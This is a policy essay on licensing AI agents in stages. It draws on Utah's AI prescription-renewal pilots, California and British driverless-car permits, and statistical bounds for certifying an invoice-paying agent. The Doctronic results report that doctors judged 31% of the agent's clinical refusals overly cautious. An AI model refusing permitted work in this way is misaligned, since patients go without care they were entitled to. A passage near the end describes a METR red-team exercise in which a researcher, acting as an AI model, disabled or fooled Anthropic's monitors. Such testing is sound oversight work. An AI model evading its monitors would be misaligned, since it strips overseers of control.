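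Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel endorsed this approach in *JAMA* in April 2026. Their proposal would require an AI to match the median human score on the US medical licensing examinations and any relevant specialist examination. Bergman gave Penn LDI the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. After its supervised period, the AI might be licensed there to take patients' histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician. A clinic with no doctors, however, has nobody to supervise the AI's residency. Doctors elsewhere would have to review the cases remotely, or the AI would have to train in one place and work in another.

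The two groups divide supervision differently. Bressman and colleagues would ideally create a federal digital licensing board, but they also describe a version that uses existing bodies, in which the FDA would assess systems before release, selected health systems would run the residencies, and state medical boards would handle complaints and discipline. A board could put an AI system on probation, require a software patch or revoke its licence. Bergman's group wants Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees. Its certificates would bind the states, which would still set rules on scope and supervision.

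Bressman and colleagues would tie liability to the AI's autonomy. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable when the AI had a restricted licence or performed riskier functions. Developers would become liable as the AI gained autonomy, for example over low-risk tasks. This gives developers a reason to be careful about asking for more autonomy, but it doesn't settle how companies that each built part of a system would divide liability.

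*Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial published alongside the proposal (Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye, 2025), calls it a "clever thought experiment" and identifies two practical obstacles: deciding who is responsible and finding regulators with enough expertise. Bergman's account also leaves open how many patients a residency should include and what counts as adequate performance. Bressman still asks what it would mean for a hospital to credential a licensed AI locally.

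### Utah's prescription trial

Utah signed an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, in October 2025. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) describes the company's system as an autonomous AI agent. A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The agent checks the prescription against a record of dispensed drugs, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug or change a dose.

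The legal basis is a waiver. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state's licensing division promises not to take action against the company for unlicensed practice when the agent renews prescriptions within the agreed terms. The waiver lasts 12 months, and the Office can end it at any time for any reason. Patients keep their right to sue.

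The original list had 192 drugs and supplements, including contraceptives, blood thinners, and treatments for high blood pressure, asthma and depression. It excluded controlled substances and injections.

A licensed doctor's name appears on every prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* presents this as a way to keep someone accountable, and states that the licensing standards for the professionals involved are unchanged. But under the Doctronic agreement, the division will not discipline a doctor for relying on the agent if the doctor is only the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. An injured patient could still sue, but the threat of losing a licence is much weaker.

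Companies must now carry malpractice insurance that covers AI, or insure themselves, before they enrol a patient. The agreement Doctronic signed in 2025 did not require this.

Utah has since approved more trials. Legion Health's agent renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. Nolla Health's system goes further and issues first prescriptions, though only for creams and other topical treatments for milder acne. It can choose only from treatments approved in advance, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). All three companies start with a doctor approving every decision:

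| Company | A doctor approves each prescription first | A doctor reviews each prescription afterwards | A doctor reviews only a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs (originally 250 patients in total) | The next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month |
| Legion Health | 250 requests, with over 98% agreement required | The next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement required | A random sample each month |
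| Nolla Health | 100 patients | 500 patients, reviewed daily | A sample each week |

Doctronic's change to 250 prescriptions per group is an improvement. Under the old rule, the agent could have advanced after renewing mostly allergy tablets, and then renewed blood thinners without a doctor's prior approval. The company also needs permission from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to advance. However, its original agreement listed agreement and escalation rates to measure but set no pass mark for any of them. The Office did set numerical targets for Legion.

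### The first results

Doctronic's pilot was still in its first stage when Utah published five months of results in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors thought renewal was appropriate in 97% of cases.

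The 97% figure is biased upward because only disagreements went to a second doctor, whose opinion could turn them into agreements. A fairer test would also have sent some of the approved cases to a second doctor. The 91% figure would fall short of the 98% that Utah requires of Legion, though the two agents handle different drugs. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the agent about as often as with one another.

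When the agent declined a renewal on clinical grounds, doctors agreed 69% of the time and thought it overly cautious the other 31%. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more. That would help patients who were waiting needlessly, but it would also change the agent the doctors had been checking, so some of the early evidence would no longer apply.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and the state has started an independent review. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk in the cases of disagreement as minor to moderate. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit, and the Office did not yet have robust evidence that the scheme benefited patients.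 Because a doctor approved every renewal, the lack of serious incidents shows little about how safe the agent would be without that approval.

### Objections from doctors

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the Doctronic trial immediately. The board had learned of the trial only after the service went live. Its members argued that every renewal needs a clinical decision, because a patient who keeps renewing without one may stay on an outdated treatment for years. Drug Topics (2026) reported another objection, that the agent can't take a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, which treats high blood pressure.

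The state refused the next day, replying in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. That answered the worry about the first stage but not about the later ones. In May, the campaign group Public Citizen (2026) complained that human review in such trials becomes intermittent as the AI gains independence.

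The Office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, which is no longer on the list. The Office also proposed that the agent ask about signs of bleeding before renewing a blood thinner, and that patients on blood thinners see a doctor after about 90 days. It told Doctronic to drop terms of service that disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees.

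The memorandum describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but it also proposes blood tests for patients taking some of the listed drugs. The safety of a narrow scope therefore depends on the judgement of whoever draws up the list.

### AI as a clinician under federal and state law

Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's trial raises the question of whether its system is a medical device that needed FDA review first. The FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene in Utah's renewal programme, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). A company that relied on that signal would risk FDA enforcement if the agency changed its position.

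The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let an AI system prescribe drugs without a human's approval. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* notes that a state would still have to authorise the system. The bill would also require the FDA to have approved, cleared or authorised it, so the system would need a state's permission as well as device review.

ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill from a group that drafts legislation for conservative state lawmakers, would license the company that runs a clinical AI service, as the Idaho and Iowa bills would have done. The Cicero Institute argues that insurers have no way to reimburse AI care without a licence, so companies have to charge patients directly.

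Other state laws take the opposite approach. Since January 2026, California has prohibited AI products from using titles or wording that implies a licensed health professional is giving the advice. Nevada and Illinois restricted AI therapy in 2025, and Nevada's law forbids providers from claiming that their AI can deliver professional mental health care. Utah requires disclosure when someone in a regulated occupation uses AI to deal with a customer. These laws protect patients from being misled. They could coexist with a licence for AI if it had a distinct title, since a patient who saw "licensed" beside a chatbot's name might otherwise assume it had a doctor's training.

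### Does passing the examination show enough?

Medical exam questions usually describe a patient and ask for the diagnosis or the next step. Someone else has already talked to the patient, picked out the important symptoms and left out most of the irrelevant ones. This shortcut is reasonable for human candidates, who also spend years with patients before they practise alone. An AI system can learn to answer the questions without ever having had to get a clear account from a frightened patient.

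In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors, and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each participant to use one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

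When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3% on average. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure.

Much of the trouble came from how people and the models communicated. People left out important details and sometimes missed the right answer when a model gave it. The models could also respond very differently to similar messages. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in much the same way, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither the models' exam scores nor tests with simulated patients predicted how badly real people would do.

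The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024, and current models may be much better at drawing out missing details. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and someone with real symptoms might describe them more fully. The figures are therefore probably a poor guide to how often a current system would fail, but they are still good evidence against using an examination score to predict what happens when patients use a system.

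More recent evidence comes from AI systems that interview patients. In its application to Utah, Doctronic cited its own study of 500 urgent-care video or phone consultations. Its AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan was consistent with the clinician's in 99.2%. These results can't be compared directly with Bean's, but asking patients a set series of questions should prevent some of the omissions that Bean and colleagues saw. This is another reason to test the whole agent, including its interview, instead of the model alone.

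Utah's reviews have a blind spot similar to the examination's, because the doctors judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered. If the agent failed to ask about a recent fall, the reviewer might approve a blood thinner without knowing the patient had fallen. Doctors could catch such omissions by interviewing a random sample of patients again without seeing the agent's notes.

The examination is still worth requiring for entry, because it is cheap to administer and would exclude systems that lack basic medical knowledge. But nearly all of today's leading models would probably pass, so it would be a poor way to choose between them. The median is also a less reassuring standard for AI than for people, because all copies of a system share its mistakes. Most of the evidence for granting autonomy therefore has to come from the supervised period.

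### The case for using existing boards

Medical boards already investigate complaints, and courts judge whether a clinician fell below the standard of care. Medicine also has guidelines on matters such as when a patient taking a blood thinner needs a check-up. Regulators of most other AI agents would have to create a standard first. For example, there is no accepted rate at which a competent clerk pays forged bills.

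Regulators can also compare medical AI with existing practice. Critics wanted the Doctronic agent to have each patient's full medical record. In its memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill, typically for 30 days, using only the pharmacy's own records, and that online clinics often renew prescriptions without a patient's earlier notes. It also cited an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so requiring full records could exclude many of the people the scheme was meant to help. The Office decided that Doctronic would encourage patients to share their records or speak to a clinician, and ask those who refused why.

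The comparison is limited. The Office conceded that a pharmacist may know the customer and an emergency doctor can examine the patient, while the agent can do neither. It also accepted that missing records matter most for long-term illnesses, which are the illnesses Doctronic treats.

The dispute over flecainide suggests that the boards' knowledge is useful. Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly raised concerns about several drugs on the list, but the Office acted on those concerns only after the service had gone live. Utah now takes new proposals to a working group of the medical board before approving them. Around 40 proposals were waiting at one point, which is a lot of work for doctors who also see patients.

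Doctors are also better able to spot a dangerous prescription renewal than to tell whether a software update has made one more likely. Utah plans to send new proposals to outside technical evaluators as well as clinical ones. One long-term model the state has proposed to its medical board would divide the work similarly, with the FDA evaluating the AI's training, the state monitoring a "digital residency", and the licensing division handling enforcement afterwards.

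## What do permits for driverless cars show?

Permits for driverless cars are the most complete working example of staged licensing for machines that act on their own. California has issued testing permits since 2014. It has since let companies remove the safety driver and charge fares, and it has taken permissions away from two companies.

### California's stages

Two state bodies share the work. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers in it. The DMV updated its rules in April 2026, as it announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). For ordinary cars, the stages are now:

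| Stage | Who sits in the driver's seat | Evidence required first | Fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained safety driver | Tests in controlled conditions and a safety case | No |
| Driverless testing | Nobody | 50,000 miles with a safety driver, with records of crashes, hard braking and system failures | No |
| Driverless deployment | Nobody | 50,000 miles of driverless testing, with similar records and a safety case | Yes, with the CPUC's approval |

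California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the conditions for testing with a safety driver and then without one. The company must show it could pay $5 million in damages. Its safety drivers need three years with a licence, a nearly clean record and training on the system. Each month, the company must report every time a driver took over because the system failed. To remove the driver, it also needs remote staff who can answer an emergency official's call within 30 seconds, and it must be able to order its cars out of an area within two minutes.

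Fifty thousand miles is far too few to compare a car's crash rate with that of human drivers, so the company has to rely heavily on its safety case to show that the car is safe. The safety case covers matters such as how the company tests its software, protects it from hackers and investigates incidents. The DMV may consult outside experts about it. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each step, rather than 50,000.

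Each company declares the conditions in which its car is designed to work, such as roads, speeds and weather, rather than following one standard list set by the state. Engineers call these conditions the car's operational design domain. The company also certifies that the car cannot drive itself outside them. When the state approves the permit, these conditions become its limits. Early permits were narrow. According to TaxiPoint's *FULLY AUTONOMOUS FARE PAYING TAXIS ARRIVE*, the first driverless taxi permit let Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, run 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets. The cars could drive at up to 30 miles an hour between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., but not in heavy rain or fog.

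California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a new approval before a company adds a road type, area, operating hours or vehicle model, raises the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour, or removes a weather restriction. The company must submit an updated safety case and test for another 25,000 miles. The list of changes does not include new versions of the driving software. Deployment permits also have no expiry date. The invoice agent's permit would need a stricter rule that also covered changes of AI model.

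A company needs separate permission to carry passengers. CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* describes pilot schemes that allow free rides in test cars and deployment schemes that allow fares, each tied to the matching DMV permit. A driverless taxi company must also submit a passenger safety plan that explains how riders will find the right car, reach staff and get help if someone threatens them.

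Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has expanded this way, one area at a time. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that Waymo won approval to charge fares for driverless rides in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County in August 2023, added parts of Los Angeles in 2024 and reached San José in 2025. The DMV approved a much larger area in November 2025. The CPUC approved it nine months later, after asking how Waymo would keep unaccompanied children out of its cars and protect riders during a major disruption.

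San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys. The CPUC's staff replied that the DMV was responsible for safe operation on the roads, and that local control belonged in a different proceeding. Splitting a permit between two regulators lets each concentrate on what it knows, but someone with a reasonable objection can easily take it to the wrong one.

Few companies get through all the permit stages. The California State Assembly counts 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver, six that have received a permit for driverless testing, and three that have received a permit for driverless deployment. Those three remain under observation. Since July 2026, police who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to send its manufacturer a notice. The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules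 Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her too. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

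Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise's staff did not mention what happened next. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video ten days after the first meeting. On 24 October, the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless-testing permits. Its main reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

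Cruise maintained that it had shown the DMV the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered. The staff knew about the dragging but relied on the video to show it instead of mentioning it themselves. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to federal safety regulators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

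Cruise recalled 950 cars to fix their software, but restoring the DMV's confidence was much harder, since nearly everything a regulator knows about a driverless fleet comes from the company. If a company's account of a crash omits that its car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, the regulator has reason to doubt its mileage, failure reports and safety case as well. The DMV cited both unsafe cars and misrepresentation when it suspended the permits, so it is unclear whether Cruise would have kept them if it had been candid. But the current rules still allow immediate suspension for misrepresenting safety information, which seems right for any licence that relies on the holder's own records.

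The DMV discovered the omission because the crash happened on a public street and other agencies were investigating it. An AI agent's deployer, however, may be the only party with a record of what the agent did. A licensing authority would therefore need its own access to the logs, or a copy the deployer could not edit.

Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so the DMV in effect moved it back to the first stage. A regulator could do the same to the invoice agent by again requiring a clerk to approve every payment.

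### Waymo and the freeways

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101, a freeway south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo car appeared to try to drive around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state.

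Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the construction closure and that its cars hit nothing, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The DMV did not have to wait for an injury, because its rules let it act at once on an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. A company can ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

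The problem had also occurred before. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that Waymo cars had driven into construction zones in May, after which the company accepted restrictions and made corrections. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis over the fault. The November incidents showed that those measures had not been enough. Three cars making the same mistake at one site also illustrates the danger that copies of the same system can share a fault.

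Waymo continued its city service, and Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that it was still giving more than half a million rides a week. The company also paused freeway rides in its markets outside California, although the state's order did not apply there. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists those markets as Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

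The April rules had given the DMV explicit power to restrict part of a permit, by limiting a fleet's size, roads, hours or weather, or by requiring a person in the car again. This makes it easier for a regulator to act early. The DMV might well have hesitated over two incidents that hurt nobody if its only option had been to stop every Waymo in California.

The DMV banned Waymo's cars from freeways, although its main complaint was about construction zones. A ban on entering closures would have achieved little, since the cars had already failed to stay out of them. Waymo can reliably obey the wider ban because a car can tell from its map whether a road is a freeway. Similarly, if the invoice agent paid a forged bill for building work, a regulator could withdraw the agent's permission to pay builders but let it keep paying electricity bills. That works only if the permit lists these categories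 of payment separately and the bank can tell them apart.

Waymo must convince the DMV that it has fixed the problem before its cars can use freeways again. The rules require data on how the company has dealt with the deficiencies, but they don't specify how many test miles the cars must drive or how many closures they must handle correctly. Because one correction has already failed, the DMV would be wise to ask for tests on closures that Waymo has not seen in advance.

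### Waymo's safety record

The ban came less than two months after Waymo published its best safety figures. Sataua reports the company's finding that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes Waymo's announcement, which gives the difference as 841 crashes. Together, these figures imply about 185 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,026.

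Waymo did the analysis itself. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company described the method in 2025, when the fleet had driven 56.7 million miles. They calculated a human crash rate from police records and estimates of the miles people drove in the same areas. They gave more weight to the places where Waymo drove most, and raised the number of human crashes to account for injury crashes not reported to the police. Each adjustment is reasonable, but the result depends on them. Overestimating the unreported crashes, for example, would make Waymo look safer than it is.

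Independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, which examined about 50 million Waymo miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers.

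The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers is strong, though the exact size of the advantage is uncertain. This evidence is consistent with the freeway ban. A car that enters a construction site and hits nobody isn't counted as an injury crash, and an average over hundreds of millions of miles can hide a rare situation that the cars handle badly. A regulator therefore needs both the average crash rate and reports of near misses.

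By the end of November, Waymo had issued two more safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). California's rules let the DMV immediately suspend permission for any cars under an open federal recall of their driving system, so a company may have to stop using the cars as well as repair them.

### Britain's three permissions

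Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility more clearly than California's rules do. The government authorises a type of vehicle if it can drive itself safely and legally in specified places and circumstances. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how it drives. That company must be of good repute and have the money and competence to meet its obligations.

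The third permission depends on whether anyone in the vehicle could take over. Some vehicles will have a "user-in-charge", who can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. This person must take control when the car signals them to, and stays responsible for matters such as insurance. A vehicle that makes journeys without a user-in-charge needs a licensed operator to detect and respond to problems. One company may be both the self-driving entity and the operator.

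This would suit the invoice agent well. A regulator could authorise version 3.2 of the agent, hold its developer answerable for how that version handles bills, and license the company as its deployer once the clerk stopped approving payments. The developer would have to answer for a wrong payment if a bad update caused it, and the company would if it had ignored an alarm. The two could still blame each other in a hard case, but each would have accepted its duties in advance.

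The Act also addresses the problem that ended Cruise's service by making it an offence for these companies to give the regulator false safety information or to withhold information. The offence is more serious if someone dies or is badly injured as a result. Senior managers can also be liable.

The Act sets a higher safety standard than the average driver. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Waymo's human baseline includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a car could beat it and still fall short of the British standard. For an agent that handles bills, the equivalent would be a comparison with a good, attentive clerk.

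The Act became law in May 2024, but its main scheme can't operate without detailed regulations. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027, so on that timetable nobody can yet hold an authorisation or an operator's licence under it. The government also brought forward a separate permit for services that resemble taxis and buses, so that companies could run pilots without a safety driver from spring 2026. A taxi-like service needs the consent of the local licensing authority. San Diego's transit agency wanted that kind of say but did not get it. Britain has a good design for dividing responsibility, but there is no record yet of how well it works.

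### What software agents lack

Driving is difficult, but it is a single task. A car has to reach a destination without hitting anything or breaking traffic law, and a map and a weather report describe most of the conditions it works in. An agent that only handles invoices has a similarly bounded task. A general-purpose agent might book a flight and then rewrite a database, and a regulator could infer almost nothing about its database work from a good record of booking flights.

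Regulators can also count the miles that driverless cars travel. Driving a mile in San Francisco is harder than driving one in Phoenix, but researchers can compare human and driverless miles in the same city. Most AI agents' work has no comparable unit. An agent's actions range from opening a file to deleting one, so an error rate per million actions would depend mainly on how many trivial actions the agent took. For an agent that handles a company's bills, errors per bill would be a better measure, provided that the company counts electricity bills separately from builders' invoices.

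A crash is usually obvious and often leaves damage, witnesses and a police report. Federal rules also require companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. An agent's mistake, such as paying a forged bill that looks routine or sending a customer's details to the wrong person, may go unnoticed for months. A licensing scheme would therefore have to specify which errors deployers must report, and to check a sample of work that nobody had complained about.

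The human baseline for cars comes from decades of police records and traffic surveys. No public body collects similar data on clerks' mistakes, so the company would have to build its own baseline by auditing a year of its clerk's payments before the agent took over. Companies with different suppliers couldn't rely on the result. A regulator could pool audits from many companies if they all recorded mistakes in the same way.

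Driverless cars also face fewer deliberate attacks than the invoice agent would. Pedestrians and other drivers can be careless, but few study a driverless car to find out how to make it crash. Fraudsters would study the invoice agent, and once one of them found a bill that fooled it, others could send the same bill to every company using that version. So although a million safe miles are good evidence about the next thousand on the same roads, a million correct payments are weaker evidence about the next payment, because the bill may come from someone who has learned how the agent works.

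## How much testing would justify a licence?

In the example stages, the invoice agent could start paying small bills alone once a clerk had approved 1,000 of its payments with none to the wrong payee. But an agent that sends one payment in 500 to the wrong payee would have about a 14% chance of making 1,000 payments without a mistake. Before relying on a clean record, a certifier needs to know how high the error rate could still be.

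### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent has the same probability, *p*, of making a serious error on every bill, such as paying the wrong account or paying a bill that the company doesn't owe. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so an error on one bill doesn't change the chance of an error on the next. The probability that the agent makes no serious error is then 1 − *p* for one bill and (1 − *p*)ⁿ for *n* bills.

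The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which the agent would have only a 5% chance of a clean run:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For more than a few dozen trials, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 error-free trials, and showing it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

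Now suppose a large company that makes 500 payments a day, or 125,000 in a working year of 250 days, wants to use the agent:

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Time needed at 500 payments a day | Wrong payments a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2 working days | 375 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 6 working days | 125 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 60 working days | 12 or 13 |
| 375,000 | 0.0008% | 3 working years | 1 |

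Showing that an agent makes less than one serious error a year takes about three years of ordinary work without any such error, however many bills it handles. A certifier could speed this up by testing the agent on old or invented bills, but would need 375,000 that really differ from one another.

A test that allows no errors also rejects some good agents. If the standard is 1 error in 1,000 bills, an agent with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would still fail a 3,000-bill test about 26% of the time. The certifier could allow one error, but would then need about 4,740 bills for the same bound. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% would lengthen the zero-error test to about 4,600 bills, and lowering it to 50% would shorten the test to about 700.

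The certifier still has to choose an acceptable error rate, and the size of the possible losses can help. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the company would make one wrong payment every two days on average. If each were for the full $5,000, it would lose $2,500 a day. To cut that to $250, the agent would need an error rate of 1 in 10,000, which takes 30,000 clean trials to support. Lowering the limit to $500 per payment would also cut the loss to $250 a day, and would require only 3,000 clean trials. This is a good reason to start an agent on a low limit.

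### 275 million miles

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. American road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than this. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

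That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars' death rate were about the same as that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or roughly 400 years for the same fleet. Less serious crashes are far more common, so a few million miles without one could provide useful evidence about their rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before they went on sale, and that regulators would need rules that could change as evidence came in. Waymo's cars have since driven nearly 275 million miles, but the company had to put them into service to reach that distance.

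The invoice agent is easier to test because the company can tolerate an occasional wrong payment and a trial costs very little. An agent that controls a power station would be more like the cars, because its worst errors would have to be so rare that no practical test could measure how often they happen.

### Three thousand similar bills

The 3/*n* rule assumes independent trials, but test bills often come in groups. Suppose the certifier collects 30 bills from each of 100 suppliers. Each supplier's bills all have the same layout, so an agent that misreads the account number on one bill will probably misread it on others from that supplier.

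Statisticians measure this similarity with a within-group correlation, written ρ. It is 0 if the results within a group are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With groups of *m* trials, the effective sample size is approximately:

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

For 3,000 bills in groups of 30 and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8. The effective sample is therefore about 441 bills, and the upper bound on the error rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.7%. At 500 payments a day, that could mean more than three wrong payments a day instead of one every two days.

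Adding more bills from the same suppliers would hardly help. Even with a million bills from each of the 100 suppliers, the effective sample would stay below 500. But if the certifier collected five bills from each of 600 suppliers, the effective sample for the same 3,000 bills would be about 1,670, and the bound would fall to 0.18%. A test report should therefore give the number of suppliers and layouts as well as the number of bills.

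The certifier can't estimate the correlation from a test that produced no errors, so it would have to use an earlier version's mistakes or make a cautious assumption. The formula is also only an approximation for rare errors, so the 0.7% is a rough guide.

### Copies that fail together

Similarity between copies of an agent also matters after it receives its licence. Suppose 1,000 companies each employ a clerk who has a 1-in-1,000 chance of paying a forged bill on any given day. If the clerks err independently, the companies will together pay about one forged bill a day. If the companies replace their clerks with copies of one agent, the average could stay the same, but they might pay no forged bills for 999 days and 1,000 on the next. A bank's fraud team could handle one case a day much more easily than 1,000 at once.

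Agents from different developers may also share faults, since most use one of three model families. Staufer and colleagues warn that this dependence creates possible single points of failure, for example if an update makes a model less safe.

A bound on the average error rate isn't enough to decide how widely to deploy an agent. The certifier could approve a version for ten companies first, then let more companies use it as records from the first ten come in. That would limit the damage from a shared fault, and ten companies' suppliers would provide more varied evidence than one company's.

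### Harms outside the count

The error rate gives a duplicate $40 payment the same weight as a forged bill for $4,900. Engineers in older industries set separate targets for the worst failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule, proving that through flying alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophic error, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Aviation engineers therefore also model how a system could fail. The invoice agent's permit also reduces the reliance on testing by capping each payment and the daily total, which limits the loss from failures the tests missed.

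The formula also holds only if the test bills are a random sample of the bills the agent will handle. Suppose 2% of next year's bills come from a new foreign subsidiary, the test included none like them, and the agent gets half of them wrong. Those bills alone would produce an overall error rate of 1%, ten times the 0.1% bound from 3,000 trials without an error.

Random test bills are also a poor guide to fraud, because fraudsters would look for bills that fool the agent. The certifier should also hire people to attack the agent, and report how much skill and time they needed. In one such test, a researcher from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, spent weeks inside Anthropic acting in place of an AI model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort (METR, 2026). METR thought it would be very hard for the models of the time to do the same, because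 monitoring of the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have exposed the attempt almost immediately. The test showed Anthropic what to monitor, though it didn't give an error rate.

Finally, the certifier can count only the errors that someone notices. If reviewers catch half of the agent's mistakes, 3,000 apparently clean trials count as only 1,500, and the bound doubles to 0.2%. The seeded checks used for promotion would also help estimate the reviewers' detection rate. If a reviewer catches 18 out of 20 planted errors, that rate is about 90%, and the certifier would need about 3,330 trials instead of 3,000.

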